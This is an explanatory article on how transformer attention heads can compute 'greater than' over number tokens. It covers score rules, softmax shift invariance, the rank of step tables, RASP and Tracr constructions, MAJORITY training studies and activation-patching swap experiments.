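# How a transformer attention head can implement "greater than" over token values

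## How an attention head scores tokens

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in many of the models below, whole numbers) and predicts an output token. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and passes on a weighted mixture of those tokens' contents. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks, have since tried to work out which rules particular heads follow.

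One candidate rule is "greater than". Finding the largest number in a list, sorting, and completing a span of years with an end date later than the start all require something like it. An attention head computes dot products and then applies softmax, a fixed function. Neither operation compares two numbers in any obvious way, so the question is whether a head can use them to pick out larger numbers.

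Suppose the list 4, 9, 13 is followed by the token 6. The head attends from the position of 6, so 6 is the query token. The tokens it can attend to, 4, 9 and 13, are the key tokens.

### From tokens to attention weights

The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector. Training sets the numbers in this vector, and the standard model of Vaswani and colleagues uses 512 of them. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself: layers read from it and write to it, and whatever a layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it.

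A head reads the stream through three matrices. At the query token's position, the matrix W_Q produces a query vector. At each key token's position, W_K produces a key vector and W_V a value vector. The score for a query-key pair is

s(q, k) = (query vector · key vector) / √d

where d is the number of entries in the query and key vectors. Suppose d is 4 and the token 6 has the query vector (2, 1, 0, 1). If 13 has the key vector (2, 2, 1, 0), the dot product is 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 3. Let 9 have the key vector (1, 1, 3, 1), for a score of 2, and let 4 have (1, −1, 2, −1), for a score of 0.

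The division by √d is meant to help training. If the vector entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce scores that are larger in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, which makes the gradients used in training very small.

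Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. For scores of 0, 2 and 3 the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 28.47. The attention weights are therefore about 0.035 on 4, 0.259 on 9 and 0.705 on 13. (The token 6 may attend to itself as well; assume that its own score is too low to matter. Tokens after the query get a score of minus infinity, and so a weight of zero.)

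The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 10, 12 and 13 give the same weights as 0, 2 and 3. A token that scores one point higher than another gets e (about 2.7) times its weight. The weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight.

The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions, passes the result through an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at the query token's position. In the example, most of the head's output comes from the token 13.

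Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a model small enough to plot each of these steps on paper. It has one head, and its embeddings, queries, keys and values are all two-dimensional. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and after each plus sign it has to output the most recent even number. In the trained model, the plus sign's query vectors point towards the keys of even numbers and away from those of odd numbers, and later even numbers score higher than earlier ones. Given 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the last plus sign puts most of its attention weight on 6, although 9 and 5 are nearer. The head then adds nearly a copy of 6's value vector to the plus sign's vector, which moves it into the region of the plane where the output layers predict 6. This shows that dot products can pick out a class of numbers, in this case the even ones, regardless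 of their size.

### The QK and OV circuits

Running a model on examples shows only what a head does with those examples. To see what it would do with any pair of tokens, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices together in advance, which gives two tables.

The QK circuit holds the score for every pair of query and key tokens. In a one-layer model its entry for query token q and key token k is the embedding of q times W_Q, dotted with the embedding of k times W_K. The OV circuit shows what follows from attending: its entry for tokens k and t is the amount that full attention to k would add to the model's output score for t. Both tables have one row and one column per vocabulary item. For a language model with 50,000 tokens that makes 2.5 billion entries, but for number tokens the tables are small. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic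 Interpretability*, wrote them out for one-head models that take only the numbers 0 to 63, where each table is 64 by 64. (They also list a direct path, by which a token's embedding reaches the output without going through the head.)

Researchers usually draw both tables as heatmaps. In a QK heatmap with query tokens down the side and key tokens along the bottom, the brightest cells in the row for 6 mark the tokens that 6 would attend to most. Comparing cells in different rows is risky because, as Elhage and colleagues warn, QK entries are not comparable between query vectors. The arithmetic above shows one reason: adding 10 to a whole row brightens it without changing any attention weight. If a model adds position vectors to its embeddings, a table built from token embeddings alone also leaves out part of the score, so Gross and colleagues add an average position vector back in before reading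 theirs.

An OV heatmap shows attended tokens on the vertical axis and output tokens on the horizontal axis. A bright diagonal means that attending to a token raises that same token's output score, so attending to 13 raises the score of 13. This behavior is called copying, and it is common. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined were copying heads.

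The argument for reading the two tables separately is a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model once, record its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Any comparison the head makes between numbers must therefore happen in the QK circuit, which computes the weights.

### Why the model has to learn that 9 is more than 4

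The tokens 4, 9 and 13 are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, each with its own embedding. These embeddings are random before training, so they do not encode numerical order. The usual training loss does not supply the order either, because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If the answer is 13, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 12 or on 2. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes this loss as treating numbers as "independent nominal tokens", and contrasts it with an added loss term that penalises numerical distance.

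Token embeddings can still become ordered if order helps with the task. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers to predict which of two arbitrary tokens comes first in a hidden ranking, using only pairs that were neighbours in that ranking. With 15 tokens, the embeddings were essentially unrelated to rank at the start. At the best checkpoint they lay close to a line, and their position along the main axis correlated with true rank at 0.96. The model could also order distant pairs it had never seen in training. With further training, the embeddings fit a line less closely and accuracy on distant pairs fell.

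Singh argues that the token embeddings should form a line. Suppose one fixed direction in embedding space yields the comparison, and each token must sit at least some margin above the one below it. The shortest embeddings that satisfy this all lie along that direction, one margin apart, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours short embeddings. In the trained models, however, the tokens at the two ends sit further out than even spacing would place them. Singh attributes this to end tokens having only one neighbour, but the proof already includes that condition and still produces even spacing, so the stretch needs another explanation. The argument also treats the attention and later layers as a single readout, so it doesn't show where in the model the comparison happens.

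Embeddings need not reflect the size of numbers if the task doesn't depend on it. In the even-number model of Mahajne and Moldwin, the embeddings also began as a random scatter, and the separation of even and odd numbers settled between training steps 5,000 and 10,000. The odd numbers ended up bunched together, as expected for a task that never requires telling 3 from 9. This result comes from a single model trained with one random seed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text, Singh found the digits 0 to 9 partly in order, with a correlation of about 0.81, though along the second-strongest axis and with 0 far from the other digits.

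### Three rules a head might follow

Given embeddings that carry some order, a head could favour larger numbers in more than one way.

A ranking rule gives higher scores to key tokens with larger values, whatever the query token is. Gross and colleagues found this rule in models trained to output the largest number in a list. A threshold rule gives high scores to all key tokens above a cut-off and low scores to the rest. The cut-off may be fixed in the weights or set by the query token, and only in the second case does the rule test whether one input token is greater than another. A next-larger rule gives the highest score to the smallest key token above the query's value, which suits a model that writes out a sorted list one number at a time.

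For the list 4, 9, 13, the rules send most of the attention to these tokens:

| Rule | Query 6 | Query 3 | Query 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Threshold, fixed at 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Threshold, set by the query | 9 and 13 | 4, 9 and 13 | 13 |
| Next-larger | 9 | 4 | 13 |

When the query token is 10, all four rules give the same result, so the attention pattern from that one input can't show which rule the head follows. The QK heatmap distinguishes them better. With numbers in increasing order on both axes, a ranking rule makes every row brighten steadily from left to right, and a fixed threshold produces a vertical edge at the cut-off. If the query sets the threshold, the edge follows the diagonal and the bright cells fill a triangle. A next-larger rule produces a bright stripe just to the right of the diagonal.

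A dot product can test exactly whether a key token is greater than the query token, if the vectors are long enough. An appendix to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives a construction that works for any yes-or-no relation between two tokens. For "greater than", the query token 6 gets a vector with a 1 in slot 6 and zeros everywhere else, and each key token gets a vector with a 1 in every slot whose number it exceeds. Their dot product is the value in slot 6 of the key vector, which is 0 for the token 4 and 1 for 9 and 13. With these scores, softmax would still put about 16% of the weight on 4, but multiplying them by ten cuts that to roughly 0.002%. The drawback is that the vectors need one slot for every number in the vocabulary, and trained heads often have fewer dimensions than that.

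*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language based on this view of attention. Its "select" operation takes keys, queries and a relation such as <, and returns a table of true and false values. Its "aggregate" operation averages the values at the true entries. In the example, selecting the numbers above 6 marks 9 and 13, and their average is 11. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into working transformer weights, with the comparison in the QK matrix and the averaging in the OV matrix. One of the paper's programs sorts a list by selecting, for each token, the tokens no larger than it and using their count to find its place. The compiled weights prove that a head can implement a comparison, but they don't show whether training would ever produce one.

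RASP and a real head differ when no token qualifies. If the query token is 20, no number in the list exceeds it, and RASP returns 0. In a real head, the softmax weights must still sum to 1. Lindner and colleagues require every input to begin with a start token, and such a token can act as a reference token. Its score does not depend on the numbers, so it receives the weight whenever every number scores below it.

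### Comparison in the MLP

A transformer can also compare numbers in the MLP, a small feed-forward network that follows the attention heads in each layer and works on each position separately. The version that Vaswani and colleagues used multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

A single MLP unit that replaces negative values with zero can compare two numbers. Suppose an attention head has copied the number a to a position that already holds b, and the vector there represents both as quantities. The unit can then compute max(0, a − b), which is positive only if a is larger than b. With b = 6, it outputs 3 for a = 9 and 0 for a = 4. The head only copies a, and may have selected it by its place in the sequence, using scores that don't depend on the size of the numbers.

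Weiss and colleagues make the same distinction in RASP, where a test such as s > 2 on the value at one position is an elementwise operation, which they assign to the feed-forward layer. A model that correctly answers "is 9 greater than 6?" could therefore be making the comparison in the attention scores, in the feed-forward layer, or partly in each.

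## Score rules that pick out larger numbers

If an attention head is to make the comparison itself, its scores have to depend on both numbers in a suitable way. An obvious candidate is a score that grows with the amount by which the key token exceeds the query token. With q for the number at the query token and k for the number at a key token, that score is

s(q, k) = β(k − q)

where β is a positive constant. The score is positive when k is larger than q and negative when k is smaller, so it looks like a test of "greater than". After softmax, however, q has no effect on where the head attends.

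### Why subtracting the query changes nothing

The attention weight on k is

exp(s(q, k)) / Σ exp(s(q, j))

where the sum runs over all key tokens j. Adding an amount c(q) to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(c(q)). The factor appears above and below the line and cancels. In β(k − q), the part −βq is an amount of this kind, because it depends on the query alone. The same holds for β(k − θ(q)), whatever cut-off θ(q) the query tries to set. The weight on k is always exp(βk) / Σ exp(βj), which does not contain θ.

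Take a list with the values 3, 7 and 12, and let β = 1:

| Cut-off θ | Scores of 3, 7, 12 | Weights on 3, 7, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2, 2, 7 | 0.0001, 0.007, 0.993 |
| 10 | −7, −3, 2 | 0.0001, 0.007, 0.993 |
| 100 | −97, −93, −88 | 0.0001, 0.007, 0.993 |

With θ = 100, no number in the list reaches the cut-off, but 12 still gets an attention weight of 0.993. The formula therefore ranks the numbers, giving the largest one the most weight for every query.

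The constant β sets how much of the weight the largest number gets. With β = 0.1, the same three numbers get weights of about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The largest number gets less weight when the others are close to it. If nine other numbers are all one below the largest, β = 1 gives the largest only 0.23, and raising that to 0.99 takes a β of about 6.8. Theorists often work with the limit in which β is infinite. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of that limit, which differ only when scores tie. On the list 3, 12, 12, average-hard attention gives each 12 half the weight, and unique-hard attention gives all of it to the leftmost or the rightmost 12.

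The query can also change β. If β(q) is negative for some query tokens, those tokens attend to the smallest number instead of the largest. If a head's query and key vectors have only one entry each, its score is the product of those two entries, so different query tokens can only rank the keys in the same order or in reverse.

A query can set a cut-off only if it changes the difference between two keys' scores. It can't do this under β(k − θ(q)), because the scores of 12 and 7, for example, differ by 5β for every query.

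### Three ways to build a cut-off

The simplest cut-off is a step in the key's own score. Every number token has its own embedding, so the score need not rise linearly with the number. A head can give a score of 5 to every number above 10 and 0 to the rest. On the list 3, 7, 12, the number 12 then gets an attention weight of 0.987. On the list 3, 12, 15, the numbers 12 and 15 get 0.498 each, whereas a ranking rule would give 15 more weight than 12. The cut-off of 10 is the same for every query token.

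When the query sets the cut-off, the head needs a table of scores with one row per query value, where the score is B if the key value k exceeds the query value q and 0 otherwise. With B = 5, a query of 6 and the list 2, 4, 5, 9, 13, the two numbers above the query contribute 2e⁵ ≈ 296.8 to the softmax sum and the three below it contribute 3, so 9 and 13 split about 99% of the attention weight equally. The shift argument does not apply here because the difference between two keys' scores can change with the query. The scores of 9 and 4 differ by 5 when the query is 6 but are equal when it is 3 or 10.

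The right size for B depends on the length of the list. With one number above the query and 99 below it, B = 5 gives the larger number only 0.60 of the attention, because the small weights on the other 99 add up. B has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of entries below the query. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, build this growth into the models they study by multiplying every score by log n, where n is the input length. They note that the Qwen language models have used such a factor.

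Another weakness of the table is that it gives the same attention weights whether all of the numbers in the list exceed the query or none of them do. If the query is 20, no number exceeds it, so all five scores are 0 and each number gets a weight of 0.2. If the query is 1, every number exceeds it, so all five scores are 5 and each number again gets 0.2.

A reference token removes this ambiguity. Let the start token have a score of 0 for every query, and let a number k have the score β(k − θ). If k is the only number in view, its weight is

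exp(β(k − θ)) / (1 + exp(β(k − θ)))

which is the sigmoid function of β(k − θ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at k = θ. With β = 2 and θ = 5, the number 6 gets 0.88 and the number 4 gets 0.12, and the start token takes the rest. The cut-off matters now because θ lowers the number's score and leaves the start token's score where it was.

Two-entry vectors are enough to produce these scores:

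- query vector: (β, −βθ(q))
- key vector of a number: (k, 1)
- key vector of the start token: (0, 0)

For β = 2 and θ = 5, the query vector is (2, −10). Its dot product with (6, 1) is 12 − 10 = 2, and its dot product with (4, 1) is 8 − 10 = −2. Multiplying the query vector by √2 cancels attention's division by √d, since d = 2 here. Setting θ(q) to q + ½ puts the cut-off between q and the next whole number, so a whole number gets a positive score only if it is greater than q.

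When the context contains several numbers, the head again ranks them and gives the largest the most weight. On the list 4, 6, 9, with the same β and θ, the scores are −2, 2 and 8. The number 9 gets 0.997 of the weight, 6 gets 0.0025 and the start token 0.0003, although 6 also exceeds the cut-off. If the query raises θ to 20, nearly all the weight moves to the start token. The query therefore controls whether the head attends to the numbers at all, but when the head does, the largest number still gets the most weight. A head that has to treat every number above the cut-off alike needs scores that level off, as they do in the table.

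### What a cut-off costs in dimensions

Levelling off is expensive. A head whose query and key vectors have d entries can only produce score tables of rank d or less, where the rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that no row among them is a weighted sum of the others. For the numbers 1 to 4, the step table (with B = 1) is:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
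|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| q = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each row from the one above it leaves a single 1, in a different column each time. The top three rows are therefore independent, and the table has rank 3. By the same argument, the table for n numbers has rank n − 1. Adding a constant to any row does not lower the rank, because it does not change the differences between columns. Subtracting the first column from the others therefore still gives n − 1 independent columns.

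An exact step table for the numbers 0 to 63 needs 63 dimensions. The construction in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* uses 64, one for each number in the vocabulary, which is only one more than necessary. The reference-token rule needs two dimensions, regardless of how many numbers there are. One dimension is not enough because the query could not move the cut-off.

A smaller head can approximate the step table. Measured by squared error, the best one-dimensional approximation to the table for 64 numbers captures 81% of it, the best two-dimensional one 90%, and the best four-dimensional one 95%. These approximations are smooth waves, so they cannot jump at the diagonal. Numbers far above or below the query get nearly the right score, but q and q + 1 get similar scores. Training minimises prediction loss rather than this squared error, so a trained head may learn a different approximation.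 Still, a small head that approximates the table will probably make most of its mistakes on numbers close to the query.

### The next larger number

A next-larger rule has to find the smallest number above q. A natural attempt is a score that peaks at q + 1:

s(q, k) = −(k − q − 1)²

An attention head can compute the score −(k − (q + 1))² with two-dimensional query and key vectors. The score expands to 2(q + 1)k − k² − (q + 1)², and the last term depends only on the query, so it cancels in the softmax. The dot product of the query vector (2(q + 1), −1) and the key vector (k, k²) gives the other two terms.

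On the list 2, 5, 8 with the query 5, the answer should be 8. The scores are −16 for 2, −1 for 5 and −4 for 8, so the head puts 0.95 of its weight on 5, the query's own number, and 0.05 on 8. The rule works when q + 1 is in the list but can fail when it is missing.

Moving the peak of a symmetric score above the query, to q + c, does not make it reliably pick out the next larger number. The score is higher at q + 1 than at q + 2 only if c is below 1.5. It is higher at the next larger number than at q itself only if the gap between them is less than 2c. Since c must be below 1.5, the rule fails whenever that gap is three or more. A next-larger rule therefore needs an asymmetric score that falls slowly above the query and drops sharply at the query and below.

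One such score subtracts a gentle slope from the step table. For example, each number k can score 20 − 2k if it is above the query and −2k otherwise. On the list 2, 5, 8, 9 with the query 5, the scores are −4, −10, 4 and 2, and the number 8 gets 0.88 of the weight. The step has to be larger than the slope times the spread of the list, or a small number below the query could score higher than the right answer. The score also inherits the rank of the step table.

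Uneven spacing makes the asymmetry possible in two dimensions. If a head represents the number k as −1/2ᵏ, each step is half as long as the one before it, and the step from q to q + 1 is longer than the whole distance from q + 1 to any larger number. A quadratic score that peaks at the position of q + 1 therefore always gives a larger number a higher score than q. In units of 1/256, the numbers 5, 6 and 8 sit at −8, −4 and −1, so for the query 5, the number 8 scores −9 and 5 scores −16. This spacing requires high precision, because over 20 numbers the last step is about 260,000 times shorter than the first. Trained sorting heads need some way to score larger numbers above q even when q + 1 is absent, since the numbers in an unsorted list usually have gaps between them.

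### RASP and Tracr

The "select" operation in RASP, a programming language by Weiss and colleagues, accepts both < and >. For the keys 0, 1, 2 and the queries 1, 2, 3, selecting with < gives a triangle of true values, from one selected key for the query 1 to all three for the query 3. Weiss and colleagues picture the corresponding attention scores as strongly negative for the unselected pairs and higher and similar for the selected ones, which is the pattern in the step table.

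"Select" compares each pair of positions separately, so a single "select" can pick out the keys that are larger than the query but not the largest key, which depends on the other keys as well. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe an extra operator, select_best, for one of their harder bracket-matching programs. It keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected keys. Selecting the keys larger than the query and keeping the smallest would give a next-larger rule. Weiss and colleagues left select_best out of the language, though they observe that softmax lets real attention make this kind of selection.

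Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, turns the table into weights. It writes a 1 for every pair that satisfies the relation and a 0 for every other pair, adds an entry for the start token, and multiplies everything by 100. Setting the added entry to ½ makes the start token a reference token. For the query 6 and the list 4, 9, 13, the scores are 0, 100 and 100, with 50 for the start token, so 9 and 13 each get half the attention. For the query 20, all three numbers score 0, so the start token gets all the attention.

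If the entry is 1, the start token always shares the attention weight equally with the selected tokens, so its share can be used to count them. With w tokens selected, the start token's share is x = 1/(1 + w), and an MLP recovers w as 1/x − 1. Tracr's sorting program counts this way. In the list 4, 9, 13, the query at 9 selects 4 and 9, so the start token gets one third of the weight. The MLP computes 3 − 1 = 2, and a second attention layer moves 9 to second place. The comparison happens in the attention scores, but the program also needs the MLP to convert the start token's share into a place in the list.

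Tracr can also combine some comparisons. To select keys that satisfy two relations at once, such as being above one number and below another, it adds the two tables and raises the start token's entry to 3/2, so that only a key with a total of 2 scores higher. Adding the tables does not work for "or", because a key that satisfies both relations scores 2, a key that satisfies only one scores 1, and after multiplication by 100 the key that scores 2 gets all the weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no choice of scores removes this problem.

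Lindner and colleagues also compressed the compiled sorting model by training a projection that squeezed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from the original's. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed around 0.8. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target place as a single quantity, whereas the compiled model used one slot per place. This suggests that even light training can replace a table with something closer to a number line. Researchers still use compiled programs as models with a known mechanism, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

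A program can also move a comparison out of the attention scores. Strobl and colleagues use a version of RASP that has only true-or-false values and a finite set of symbols. They rely on an earlier result that any attention test in this version can be rewritten to depend only on the key. For numbers from 0 to 9, one way to do this is to run ten attention operations, each with a fixed cut-off for one possible query value, and have a later step keep the result for the actual query. This gives the same output without comparing two inputs in the attention scores.

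### What one head cannot decide

A one-layer transformer needs more than one head to check that a whole list is in order, even if the list contains only 0s and 1s. Call a bit string ordered if no 1 comes before a 0, so that 00111 is ordered and 01011 is not. In *Transformer Heads Looking for Order*, van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove that no one-layer transformer with a single head decides this correctly for strings of every length, while one with two heads can. Both have an MLP after attention. The theorem keeps the model's dimensions and weights fixed as the string grows, because for a single fixed length the MLP could memorise the answers.

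In the two-head construction, the last token attends to the whole string. With x for the bit at position i and n for the length of the string, the scores are

- head A: i·n − x·n²
- head B: x·n² − i·n

For the string 00111, n is 5:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head A | 5 | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Head B | −5 | −10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Head A scores highest at position 2, the last 0, and head B at position 3, the first 1. In both cases the winner leads by 5 points. Each head then outputs its weighted average position, which is 1.993 for head A and 3.007 for head B. The MLP checks whether head B's position is one more than head A's, allowing an error of 0.2. Here it is, and the string is ordered. For 01011, head A finds the last 0 at position 3 and head B finds the first 1 at position 2, so the check fails. (Strings of only 0s or only 1s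 send head A to the last position and head B to the first, as any string that starts with 1 and ends with 0 also does. To separate these cases, each head also copies the bit it finds, and the MLP checks whether the two bits agree.)

Both heads follow ranking rules. Head A's score is n times (i − n·x), where the bit x always outweighs the position i. Head B uses the same quantity with the sign reversed. The MLP compares the two positions.

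The impossibility proof starts from the fact that a head outputs a fraction. For a given last bit, each earlier position adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and one of two fixed amounts to the denominator, depending on its bit, so both are linear in the bits. The MLP and the output layer apply a fixed number of linear tests to this fraction, and multiplying through by the denominator turns each test into a linear inequality in the bits. A one-head model therefore decides every string, however long, with some fixed number C of linear inequalities.

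There are n + 1 ordered strings of length n, and C tests have at most 2^C patterns of outcomes, so when n is large, many ordered strings must share a pattern. The C inequalities must then accept all of those strings and reject every unordered one. But some pairs of unordered strings cannot fail the same inequality. For example, 00101 and 01011 have the midpoint (0, ½, ½, ½, 1), which is also the midpoint of the ordered strings 00001 and 01111. A linear inequality that excluded both unordered strings would exclude their midpoint, and therefore at least one of the ordered strings. Each such pair needs two different inequalities. Using Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that no large enough structure can avoid, van Doornmalen and colleagues show that the number of inequalities needed grows without limit, so no fixed C is enough for every n.

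The argument fails for two heads because their fractions have different denominators. Multiplying through by both denominators produces products of the bits, so the tests are no longer linear. The result concerns exact decisions at every length, so it doesn't limit what one head can do with the short lists used in most interpretability experiments.

### Rules that can be built and rules that training finds

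Gradient descent may never reach the weights in these constructions, or may solve the task in another way. MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a bit string has more 1s than 0s, is a good test because its hand-built solution is simple. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith showed in 2022 that a head with all query and key weights set to zero is enough. Every score is then 0, so the head averages the bits, and a classifier checks whether the average exceeds one half.

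Elimadi (2026), in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, trained one-layer, one-head models with one-dimensional embeddings on this task and read the scores off the weights. In the built solution, the gap between a token's score for its own value and its score for the other value is 0. In all ten softmax models trained on odd-length strings, the gap was about 1.10, with scores near +0.55 for the same value and −0.55 for the other. This is the one-dimensional case in which the query reverses the ranking, since a query token of 1 gives 1s the higher score and a query token of 0 gives 0s the higher score.

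A gap of 1.10 gives a token of the same value three times the weight of a token of the other value. In a string with seven 1s and four 0s, a 1 then puts 84% of its weight on 1s, compared with 64% under uniform attention. If 0s and 1s favor their own value equally, the average weight on 1s across all positions is 67%, slightly further from one half than the true share of 64%. The learned rule therefore increases the majority's share before the classifier tests it. Elimadi measured the two scores only for the token 0 as query, so the symmetry is an assumption, though the plotted attention weights fit it.

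Models trained with average-hard attention behaved less regularly. With 1,000 training strings of odd length, only five of ten runs succeeded. One of them, seed 8, ended with a gap of 0.09, close to the built solution, so it is an exception to Elimadi's statement that gradient descent "never" recovers that solution. However, seed 8 resembles the built solution only in its weights, because its attention pattern was nearly all-or-nothing. Average-hard attention gives all the attention to the highest score, however small its lead.

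Ties affected training more than the type of string did. A string of even length can have as many 1s as 0s, and the training data labelled these ties 0 by convention. Models trained on odd lengths averaged 95.5% accuracy on strings of length 100. With even lengths, where about 22% of the strings were ties, accuracy fell to 70.9%, and removing the ties restored it to 95.8%. This suggests checking how the data treats equal numbers when training a model on "greater than". The evidence comes from very small models and a single Boolean function.

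Theoretical results on learning MAJORITY are mixed. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) argues that gradient descent can fail to reach weights that compute majority, even though such weights exist. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that softmax attention learns a narrower version of the problem, in which each step combines only two inputs and training supplies the correct intermediate results (teacher forcing).

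Zhu and Chiang measure how rare a task's solutions are by taking all weight settings within fixed bounds and finding the fraction that solves the task exactly on every string of length n. As n grows, this fraction approaches a constant for returning the first bit, but shrinks like 1/(n log n) for MAJORITY and like 1/n³ for returning the bit at a position named by the query. Accuracy fell in the same order. After training on strings of up to 51 bits, their models averaged 100%, 82.6% and 59.6% on the three tasks, respectively, when tested on strings ten times as long, where guessing would give 50%.

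The last of these tasks uses the same kind of quadratic score as the smooth next-larger attempt, but with positions instead of numbers. The score should peak at the named position p, but a small error in the weights shifts the peak, and part of the shift grows with p². When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that this part no longer grew with length, accuracy rose to 85.1%. A head that gets a number's size from a straight-line embedding would have the same problem with large numbers. If each number had a separately trained embedding, training could correct the errors one number at a time.

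A transformer can apparently learn to sort without comparing tokens in its attention scores. The RASP sorting program makes this comparison and needs two layers, but one-layer models that Weiss and colleagues trained to sort lists of up to 100 tokens reached 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was fairly uniform, and they seemed to count how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurred and work out the output from the counts. When Weiss and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the program's attention patterns, a two-layer model learned similar patterns and also reached 99.0% accuracy.

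## Swap experiments that test for a comparison

The one-layer sorting models of Weiss and colleagues seemed to count tokens instead of comparing them in the attention scores. Conversely, a head may attend to exactly the numbers that satisfy a "greater than" rule while the model computes its answer another way. Researchers test for this with swap experiments, in which they copy part of the model's internal state from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

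### Why an attention pattern is not proof

Neither a QK heatmap nor a high attention weight shows that the model's output depends on the head. Timkey and Linzen tested this dependence for grammar in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026). Earlier researchers had found four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen gave the model fragments such as "The woman by the window is" and forced these heads, at the verb, to attend only to "window". If the model relied on the heads, it should then have treated the window as the subject and given "dusty" a higher probability than "amused".

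The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 matches a sentence about the woman alone and 0 matches a sentence about the window alone. Forcing random sets of four other heads had a larger effect than forcing the subject heads in 12.3% of resampled comparisons, too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. With a measure based on all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is weak evidence that they are. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the output through other parts of the network. Their experiment covers one model and 48 sentences, but information about large numbers could likewise reach the output without passing through a head that attends to them.

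A head's pattern may also be less regular than its label implies. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in the language model Pythia-160M that earlier work had described as attending to the previous token. Across 150 text samples, the previous token got the highest weight only 42% of the time. They describe attention patterns as useful for forming hypotheses. Likewise, a bright triangle in a heatmap is a reason to hypothesize that a head computes "greater than".

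### The base run, the source run and the swap

The base run is the run that the experimenter changes, and the source run supplies the replacement. To test how a head uses the query token, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as the list 4, 9, 13 followed by 6, and a source input, such as the same list followed by 11.
2. Work out what each candidate rule predicts after the swap.
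3. Run the model on the source input and store the chosen vector, here the head's query vector at the last token.
4. Run the model on the base input, put the stored vector in the place of its counterpart, and let all later steps run as usual.
5. Compare the attention weights and the output with those of the ordinary base run and with the predictions.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* If inserting a component's output vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

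In the best pairs, the output predicted after the swap differs from the outputs of both ordinary runs. Suppose a model outputs the next number above the query, the base input is 4, 9, 13 with the query 6, and the source input is 2, 7, 12 with the query 11. The ordinary outputs are 9 and 12. If the query vector carries a cut-off of 11, copying it from the source run into the base run should produce 13. An output of 12 would mean that the vector carried the source run's finished answer.

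### Four swaps and what each isolates

The simplest swap exchanges two numbers in the input, turning 4, 9, 13 into 4, 13, 9. A head that attends by value will shift its attention to 13 in the middle of the list, while a head that attends by position will still attend to the last entry. This swap controls for position, but it changes the input of every component in the model, so it cannot show where the comparison happens.

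Replacing the query vector is a more specific test than replacing the input token. The token 6 stays in the input, and only this head receives a query vector made from 11. If the head's scores implement the comparison, its attention should change as if the query token were 11. If the head instead copies numbers and a later MLP compares them with the query token, the query swap should not change the output, because the residual stream still contains 6. Replacing 6 with 11 in the input should change it. Comparing the results of the two swaps therefore helps distinguish a comparison in the attention scores from one made later.

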